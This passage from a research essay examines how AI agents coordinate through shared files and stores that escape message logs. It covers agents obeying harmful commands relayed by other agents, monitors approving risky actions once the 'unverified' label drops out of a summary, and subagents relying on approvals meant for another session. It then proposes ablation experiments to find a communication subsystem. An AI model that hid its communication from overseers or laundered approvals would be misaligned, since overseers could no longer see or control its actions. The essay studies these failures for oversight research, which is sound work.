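Agents can inform one another through ordinary behaviour, as Quinn's robots did by moving, so a log of `SendMessage` calls is an incomplete record of their communication. Shared files, task lists and code comments can also carry messages. In a Claude Code team, a teammate that marks a task as completed makes dependent tasks available to the others. When a teammate stops work, Claude Code sends that teammate's final answer to the lead without a `SendMessage` call.

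*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) includes files in its maps of how coding teams communicate, because many agents can read the same file, while a direct message reaches only one agent. Requiring teams to coordinate through files greatly reduced the number of tokens the agents wrote on one task but increased costs on another.

Agents may coordinate this way without being told to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could write to a store, but nobody told them that they shared it or asked them to collaborate. They succeeded jointly in 49 of 50 simulated worlds in one version and 47 of 50 in another, which a second researcher built from a written protocol. When each agent had the same interface but a private store, they succeeded in none. Because the agents coordinated through the store, a log of direct messages would not have recorded any of it.

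Whether GPT-6 Astra agents read each other's entries depended on an instruction that doesn't mention communication. When the prompt told them to check their workspace again before submitting, they read the entries in 50 of 50 worlds. Without that instruction, they read them in one. To know which channels were in use, an overseer would have to consider instructions like this as well as the list of tools.

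Recording every file that agents write would help, but the overseer would also need to know who read each file. Even then, it may be unclear whether a code comment was meant for a colleague or for whoever maintains the program later. If agents exchanged internal activations instead of text, the overseer would have no words to read.

### Instructions from a colleague

For the agent that receives it, a message is an observation that may contain an instruction. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same words can be an instruction in one context and data in another. "The tests need the new password", for example, might be a status report or a request to send the password. The paper gives the system prompt the most authority, followed by the user, the conversation history and tool results, with no separate level for a colleague. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM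 Agents* (2026) argues that agents need more levels because they read from so many sources, while current schemes give every instruction in the same type of message equal authority.

Ranking one instruction above another doesn't ensure that a model will follow the ranking. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested conflicting instructions in 1,080 scenarios. Which instruction the model followed depended partly on whether they appeared in the same message. In both families of Qwen models, putting an instruction in the system prompt didn't prevent a later one from overriding it.

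Models can also trust other agents too readily. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti et al., 2025) tested 18 models, and all of them carried out harmful commands when another agent asked. Seventeen also did so when the commands came directly in the prompt, and 15 when they came in a retrieved document. But the models that refused a command from one of those sources carried out the same command when another agent sent it. The models date from mid-2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

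Developers therefore add rules outside the model. Claude Code doesn't let messages approve permission requests, and it doesn't let an agent that was refused permission for an action get round the refusal by passing the action to a teammate. In auto mode, the classifier treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted. In A2A's `AUTH_REQUIRED` state, an agent pauses a task until it has the credentials or approval it needs. Entering that state doesn't authorise anything, and a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages.

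Although a message can't grant permission under these rules, starting a new agent can pass permission on. Claude Code teammates usually begin with the lead's permission mode, and Codex subagents inherit the user's approval settings. Claude Code also approves a teammate's plan without the lead reviewing it, though the teammate's edits and commands still need the usual permissions. *Approval Laundering* (2026) lists a related failure, in which a subagent relies on an approval the user gave to the main session. Its remedy ties each approval to a particular agent, so software can detect when a different agent relies on it.

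### Losing the word "unverified"

A claim of authority can also become more convincing as agents pass it on. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested this with 40 risky actions that would be legitimate with proper authorisation, such as giving a contractor access to an analytics dashboard. A language model acting as a safety monitor read a short note, then approved or refused the action. Hu varied only what the note said about authorisation. The table shows the approval rates for five of the 11 monitors.

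| Monitor | No claim | "Authorised", marked unverified | "Authorised", no label | "Authorised", marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the claim had no label, the first four monitors treated it almost as if someone had verified it. But labelling the claim as unverified made them more cautious than they were with no claim. For Qwen2.5-14B, removing the unverified label raised approval by 88.6 points, while adding an unlabelled claim to a note that had no claim raised it by only 22.4. The second figure is a better measure of how much the monitor trusts an unsupported claim.

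Ordinary software can remove the label without any attacker. When Hu had five models compress notes for storage, they dropped the unverified status in 36 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In a full chain with a summariser, a compressed memory and a monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 0–5 per cent to 57–81 per cent. But the monitors had also judged poorly with the label intact, refusing 47 to 100 per cent of legitimate requests.

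Better summaries helped only partly. With a summariser that kept the wording about verification 98 per cent of the time, the monitors still approved 43 to 48 per cent of risky actions. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others still approved risky actions or began refusing legitimate ones. Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim, so that rewriting the text can't remove it. Claude Code stores the sender's identity in a similar way, but that shows only who made a claim, not whether anyone checked it.

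### Watching messages, actions or outcomes

Messages show what agents told one another, which can differ from what they did. *AECP* (2026) describes three causes of failure that Khatua and colleagues found in coding teams with their benchmark CooperBench. In one, an agent promises a change but never makes it, and its partner works as if it had. An overseer reading the messages would see a sensible agreement, so AECP records the commitments and checks the finished code against them.

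A check of the final result catches such failures no matter how the agents communicated. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes teams that coordinate through a shared board, bug reports and proposed code changes, and separate agents review the changes before they enter the project. But a check of the final result comes too late to stop a payment, and it would have missed the medical record in the healthcare case.

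Overseeing all actions gives the widest coverage, since it includes messages, file edits and commands. It can also stop a harmful request when the recipient tries to carry it out, even if the request arrived by an unmonitored route. However, it produces many records, and it is hard to work out which actions informed whom. Controls on actions also need testing. *Instant Software Factories* found that limiting an agent's list of tools didn't enforce its permissions on GitHub, the site that hosted the code, so the paper's set-up procedure tests each restriction.

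The best place for a check therefore depends on the harm. Privacy rules have to cover messages, because data leaks when the agent sends it. For deletions and payments, checking the action beforehand matters more than recording the conversation that led to it.

### If overseers could read a communication subsystem

A communication subsystem would help overseers because the agent would use it in every medium. If researchers could locate one and interpret its activity, they might be able to tell that an agent was editing a file to inform a colleague, even if the edit looked routine. They could then apply the same rules to that edit as to a `SendMessage` call. They might also be able to disable communication without impairing the agent's other abilities, although this would also stop useful warnings.

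Reading the subsystem wouldn't reveal every transfer of information. In the experiment with the shared store, nobody had told the agents that others could read their entries. An agent may have written its first entry as a note to itself. A subsystem used only for communication might then have stayed inactive, even though the agent's partner could read the note. Overseers would therefore still need records of who read what. To read the subsystem, they would also need access to the network's activations, which a company that rents a model from a developer usually doesn't have.

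If the strong claim is right, there is no dedicated communication subsystem to find. Researchers might still be able to detect that an agent is thinking about what a colleague knows, but the agent could be doing so to keep out of the colleague's way. An overseer could use that signal to decide where to look, but it wouldn't show that the agent was sending a message.

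## Experiments that would test for a communication subsystem

Someone would have to show that an agent has a communication subsystem before overseers could read or disable it. Researchers have damaged the neural networks of agents that respond to each other, but most of those agents had no information to share. Researchers have also cut or altered messages between agents, mostly without damaging the agents' networks.

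### Damaging agents that respond to each other

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025) trained two agents in a simulated arena. An explorer tried to visit new tiles, and a chaser tried to block it by colliding with it. Each agent had its own network of 256 units and could see only part of the arena.

The researchers looked for shared dimensions, which are patterns of activity in one network that rise and fall with patterns in the other. They had used the same method on pairs of mice, which had shared dimensions when they interacted but not when a divider separated them. The trained agents also had shared dimensions, but agents trained without any reward for collisions had almost none, even when they could see the same things.

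Zhang and colleagues then removed the chaser's ten strongest shared dimensions. If $h$ is the list of the network's activations and each column of $W$ is one of the ten directions, this amounts to replacing $h$ with

$$h' = h - W W^\top h$$

before the network chooses a move. With two units, activations of (2, 4) and a single direction of (0.8, 0.6), the amount along that direction is 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4. Subtracting 4 times the direction leaves (−1.2, 1.6), so both units change and neither goes silent.

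The damaged chasers collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view less and stayed farther away. Removing a similar amount of random activity had no significant effect. The chaser therefore needed these dimensions for pursuit, but the experiment doesn't test for communication, because a chaser has no reason to tell the explorer anything. The main article also doesn't report whether the damaged chasers could still explore new tiles.

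A cooperative task comes closer to testing for a communication subsystem. In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents to reach a "nose poke" location within two time steps of each other, after which both could collect a reward. The agents learned to wait if their partner was still far away. Some units, which they called "proceed" units, were most active when both agents were approaching, while "hold" units were most active when an agent had arrived and its partner hadn't.

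Disabling either the proceed units or the hold units reduced successes, but for different reasons. Agents made 73 per cent fewer pokes without proceed units, while without hold units they poked about as often as before but more often at the wrong time. Disabling random units had little effect, even when the researchers disabled enough of them to match the variance of the hold and proceed units.

This is close to a double dissociation, but the two things it separates are both parts of cooperating. An agent that hardly pokes might also fail at a task it does alone. The agents also had to watch each other but didn't have to tell each other anything.

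Jiang and colleagues ran more of the necessary controls on mice that had learned a similar task. Silencing neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, reduced successful cooperation but didn't change how far the mice travelled in an open arena or their preference for company. But the region also has roles in pain and emotion, so it isn't dedicated to cooperation. Showing that one or two other abilities survive when a part is silenced is therefore weak evidence that the part is dedicated.

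### Very small agents that communicate by moving

Other researchers have evolved agents that, like Quinn's robots, can communicate only by moving, but that do have information to share. In *Evolving Referential Communication in Embodied Dynamical Agents* (Williams, Beer and Gasser, 2008), a sender on a ring has information about where a target is, and a receiver has to go there. According to *Nectar of the Bots* (Fox and Bullock, 2022), senders that could move freely pushed and pulled the receiver to the target or waited there. When Williams and colleagues confined the sender to a quarter of the ring, it evolved distinct movements for four possible target locations.

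In *From embodied interaction to compositional referential communication*, Campos and Froese (2019) placed two identical agents on a plane and let only one sense the target. The agents had to distinguish movements that served as signals from movements that only took them somewhere. They evolved a code like the bees' dance, in which the interaction's length indicated the target's distance and the interaction's angle indicated the target's direction.

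Fox and Bullock studied a simpler version on a line, where the same three-neuron design controlled both sender and receiver. The target's position affected when the sender turned round, and so when the two agents came back into contact. In one evolved pair, the receiver finished within 0.05 units of the target in 99.2 per cent of trials, although targets could be anywhere along a stretch 0.5 units long. Removing the sender before the end of the last contact usually made the receiver less accurate.

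That intervention removed a partner rather than a neuron. Disabling neurons would also reveal little here. Each of the three receives input from a different sensor, so disabling one would cut off a sense as well as whatever else the neuron does.

### Cutting messages

Newer experiments intervene on the messages. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) reports that when trained pathfinding agents stopped sharing their changing intentions but otherwise worked as before, performance fell sharply as teams grew. Sharing only the initial intentions was about as bad. The experiment shows what information the agents need from each other, but not which part of an agent prepares it.

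*Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication* describes simulated agents that look for food and avoid predators. Cutting the connections that two agents used to communicate made them less successful. But cutting a channel, like disabling a message head, doesn't show how the rest of the network is organised.

### Changing the audience and the medium

A decisive test would damage an agent's network and separately vary whether anyone else needs the information and how the agent conveys it. In an extended version of the two-door problem, an agent with a body sees which door hides the prize, and a colleague who can't see the prize will soon have to open a door. One network produces both the agent's text and its movements.

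| Medium | A colleague needs to know | Nobody else needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Send the colleague "The prize is behind the left door" | Write the same sentence in a private log |
| Gesture | Point at the left door | Aim a scanner at the left door with the same movement |
| Object | Put a cone by the left door as a marker | Put the cone there to stop the door swinging open |

The tasks in each row require the same output from the agent and differ only in audience, while the rows differ only in medium. A communication subsystem should matter for every task in the middle column and for none in the last. The experiment should also keep the agent away from the doors when it points, because otherwise it might guide the colleague there by pushing, as the unrestricted senders did.

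The agent must decide whether to communicate. If it were always instructed to tell its colleague, a part that makes this decision would hardly be used. So in half of the trials, the colleague has already seen the prize and the agent should do nothing. The matched tasks should also require the agent to decide whether to act. For example, the log might already contain the sentence, or something else might already be holding the door shut.

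An agent could still succeed by a shortcut. In *Cognitive Distinctions as a Language for Cognitive Science*, Gaul and Izquierdo imagine asking a friend to fetch a red pen from another room. The friend returns with the right one, but may be colour-blind and have found it by reading a label. Similarly, an agent might point whenever it sees another body, without working out what anyone knows. Some trials should therefore include a bystander who has no use for the information, to check whether the agent points anyway.

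Researchers could look for candidate units using pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the colleague saw the prize. Attribution patching could rank the units by their effect on the decision to send a message. If units found using text alone also affected the decision to send messages with gestures and cones, that would be good evidence that they serve more than text.

### A selectivity score

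Let $D$ be the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after researchers disable a group of units. The group's selectivity is

$$S = D_{\text{communicating}} - D_{\text{matched}}.$$

Suppose disabling one group of units lowers accuracy by 20 points on sending messages and 18 points on writing the log. The group's selectivity is the difference, 2 points, so the units matter about equally for both tasks. If the drops were 20 and 2 points, the selectivity would be 18.

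A communication subsystem needs a high score in every medium. Here are three invented agents:

| Agent | Text | Gesture | Object | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 − 18 = 2 | 19 − 18 = 1 | 21 − 18 = 3 | 1 |
| B | 20 − 2 = 18 | 19 − 3 = 16 | 17 − 2 = 15 | 15 |
| C | 20 − 2 = 18 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0 |

Only agent B's units look like a communication subsystem. Agent C's units matter for text messages but not for other ways of telling a colleague the same thing. The lowest score is more useful than the average, because agent C's average of 6.3 would hide this difference. Researchers should also report the two drops behind each score. Drops of 60 and 42 would also give a score of 18, but units aren't dedicated to communicating if performance on matched tasks drops 42 points without them.

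The number of trials matters too. Suppose the undamaged agent is 90 per cent accurate on both text tasks, and each of the four accuracies behind the score comes from 400 separate trials. The 95 per cent margin of error is then about 7 points, so a score of 18 would be clearly above zero but a score of 2 would not.

### Making the comparison fair

An undamaged agent may do two tasks equally well even if one is easier to disrupt. For example, it might barely manage to send the right messages but write the log with a wide margin for error. Researchers could check for this by gradually disabling more random units, and adjust the tasks until performance on both declines at the same rate. They could then disable the candidate units in the same gradual way. Finding other units that matter for the log but not for messages would complete the double dissociation.

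Researchers should compare the candidates with random groups of the same size, and with random groups large enough to match the candidates' total variance in activity, as Jiang and colleagues did. They should also try several ablation methods, since the choice of method greatly affected Han and colleagues' results. Removing directions, as Zhang and colleagues did, could reveal a subsystem spread thinly over many units.

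Giving an agent separate output heads for messages and movements can create a false result. A better experiment uses one output for everything, or disables units only in the layers that the heads share.

Formatting can do the same in a language model. If the agent sends messages with `SendMessage` and writes its log with `Write`, the candidate units might respond only to the tool names. Experimenters could instead give the agent one tool that writes to a numbered destination. They would specify in the prompt which number is the colleague's inbox and which is the log, and change the numbers between trials. Both texts should go through this tool, not an ordinary chat reply, because Gong and colleagues found that starting a tool call depends on a separate signal.

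In the silent-prediction control, the agent would privately predict which door the colleague will open, so that it can avoid the colleague or reach that door first.

Finally, researchers should train some agents without partners. Jiang and colleagues found more hold and proceed units in agents that had learned to cooperate than in agents that had learned only to poke alone. If an agent that had never had a partner developed the same candidate units, those units would probably serve some purpose other than communication. But partners can also change a network in less specific ways. In *Embodied Dyadic Interaction Increases Complexity of Neural Dynamics* (Candadai, Setzler and colleagues, 2019), simulated agents' neural activity became more complex when they interacted. The agents without partners should therefore have to respond to moving objects, so that their task is about as demanding as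 interacting with a partner.

This control is hard to apply to language models, because they learn from text that people wrote largely to communicate. It would be easier with agents trained from scratch in a simulation.

### Testing the receiver

Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues found that an agent could send a code it didn't understand, so experiments need to score receiving separately from sending. Receiving is also where Sperber and Wilson would expect a dedicated module.

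Researchers would first have to confirm that the receiver uses the message. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) notes that a drop in performance after messages are destroyed doesn't show that the receiver used the specific information in them. Swapping messages is more informative. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a test that replaces a sender's symbol with a shuffled one, keeps the receiver's situation as constant as possible, and measures how the receiver's choice changes. Lowe and colleagues used a similar measure, causal influence, to detect signals that receivers ignored.

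*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a stricter version of this test for agents that exchange internal activations. One agent knows which entry in a table the team needs, and the other has the table. The researchers change that entry without changing anything the first agent sees directly, then check whether the first agent's answer changes to match. The equivalent test in the two-door problem would be to move the prize and check that the receiver goes to the new door.

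Researchers could then disable parts of the receiver and compare how this affects its use of messages and of other evidence of the same quality. The sentence "The prize is behind the left door" might come from a colleague or from an automatic sensor. An arm pointing left might belong to a colleague or to a machine that tracks the prize. A colleague might have placed the cone, or it might have rolled down a sloping floor that always leads to the prize. In each case, the two sources should be wrong equally often, so that the receiver has no reason to trust one more than the other.

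A simple code might not need much interpretation, so to test the ability Sperber and Wilson describe, the cone should sometimes mean "look here" and sometimes "keep out", depending on what the colleague knows the receiver wants. The matched machine would need an equally complicated rule. For example, its arrow could mean the opposite when a red light is on.

### What the results would mean

| Disabling the units harms | Most likely explanation |
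|---|---|
| Sending in every medium, but no matched task or silent prediction | A communication subsystem for sending |
| Sending in every medium, and silent prediction | A part for modelling other agents |
| Text messages, but not the log, gestures or cones | A part for one medium |
| Text messages and the log | A part for language or writing |
| Every task about equally | General machinery |

The same reasoning applies to receiving. A group of units necessary for both sending and receiving, and for nothing else, would be the clearest example of a communication subsystem.

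One well-replicated result like the first row would count against the strong claim. Finding only general machinery in a thorough search of a capable agent would support the weak claim, but supporting the strong claim would require the same result from many training runs and several kinds of agent. Even if 30 independent runs produced no subsystem, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on how often similar training produces one would be about 10 per cent.

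Some results would be hard to interpret. A selectivity of 8 in every medium would show some specialisation, but a dedicated communication subsystem would be at the extreme of that scale. An agent might also have separate selective units for text, gestures and cones, none of which was necessary for communicating in general.

The private log raises a different problem, since an agent that later reads its own notes is in some ways its own audience. If the candidate units mattered for messages and for notes the agent would need after losing its memory, but not for a log nobody would ever read, they might prepare information for any reader, including the agent itself. Whether that counted as a communication subsystem would depend partly on how the term is defined.

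### How a backup could hide a subsystem

A network might have two groups of units that can each handle communication alone. In an invented example, disabling the first group lowers accuracy on messages by 1 point and disabling the second lowers it by 2, but disabling both lowers it by 20. The extra loss is

$$20 - (1 + 2) = 17 \text{ points}.$$

Researchers who tested each group alone would miss the subsystem. Fukushima and Puphal saw a milder form of this in Hanabi, where blocking several conventions together reduced performance by more than the sum of the losses from blocking each one alone.

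Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since even 1,000 groups of units form 499,500 pairs. One alternative is to disable the best candidates, search the damaged network for units that have taken over their role, disable those too, and repeat. If the agent eventually can't communicate in any medium but can still do the matched tasks, the disabled groups together form the subsystem.

Researchers could also try to trigger communication rather than prevent it. They would record the candidate units' activity when the colleague needs to know about the prize, then copy it into a trial where the colleague already knows. If the agent then communicates needlessly, by sending a message, pointing or placing a cone, depending on what is available, the units can start communication in any of these media. This test would work even if the agent has a backup that takes over when the units are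 disabled. But the copied activity might only represent the belief that the colleague doesn't know, so researchers would have to check whether it also changes the agent's silent predictions.

Researchers could search small networks more completely. A network with 256 units, like those of Zhang and Jiang, has only 32,640 pairs of units, and researchers could test them all. They could start with Jiang's cooperative task and give one agent private information about where its partner should go. But a network that small may not have room for a separate communication subsystem, so finding none would be weak evidence about whether a large language model has one.
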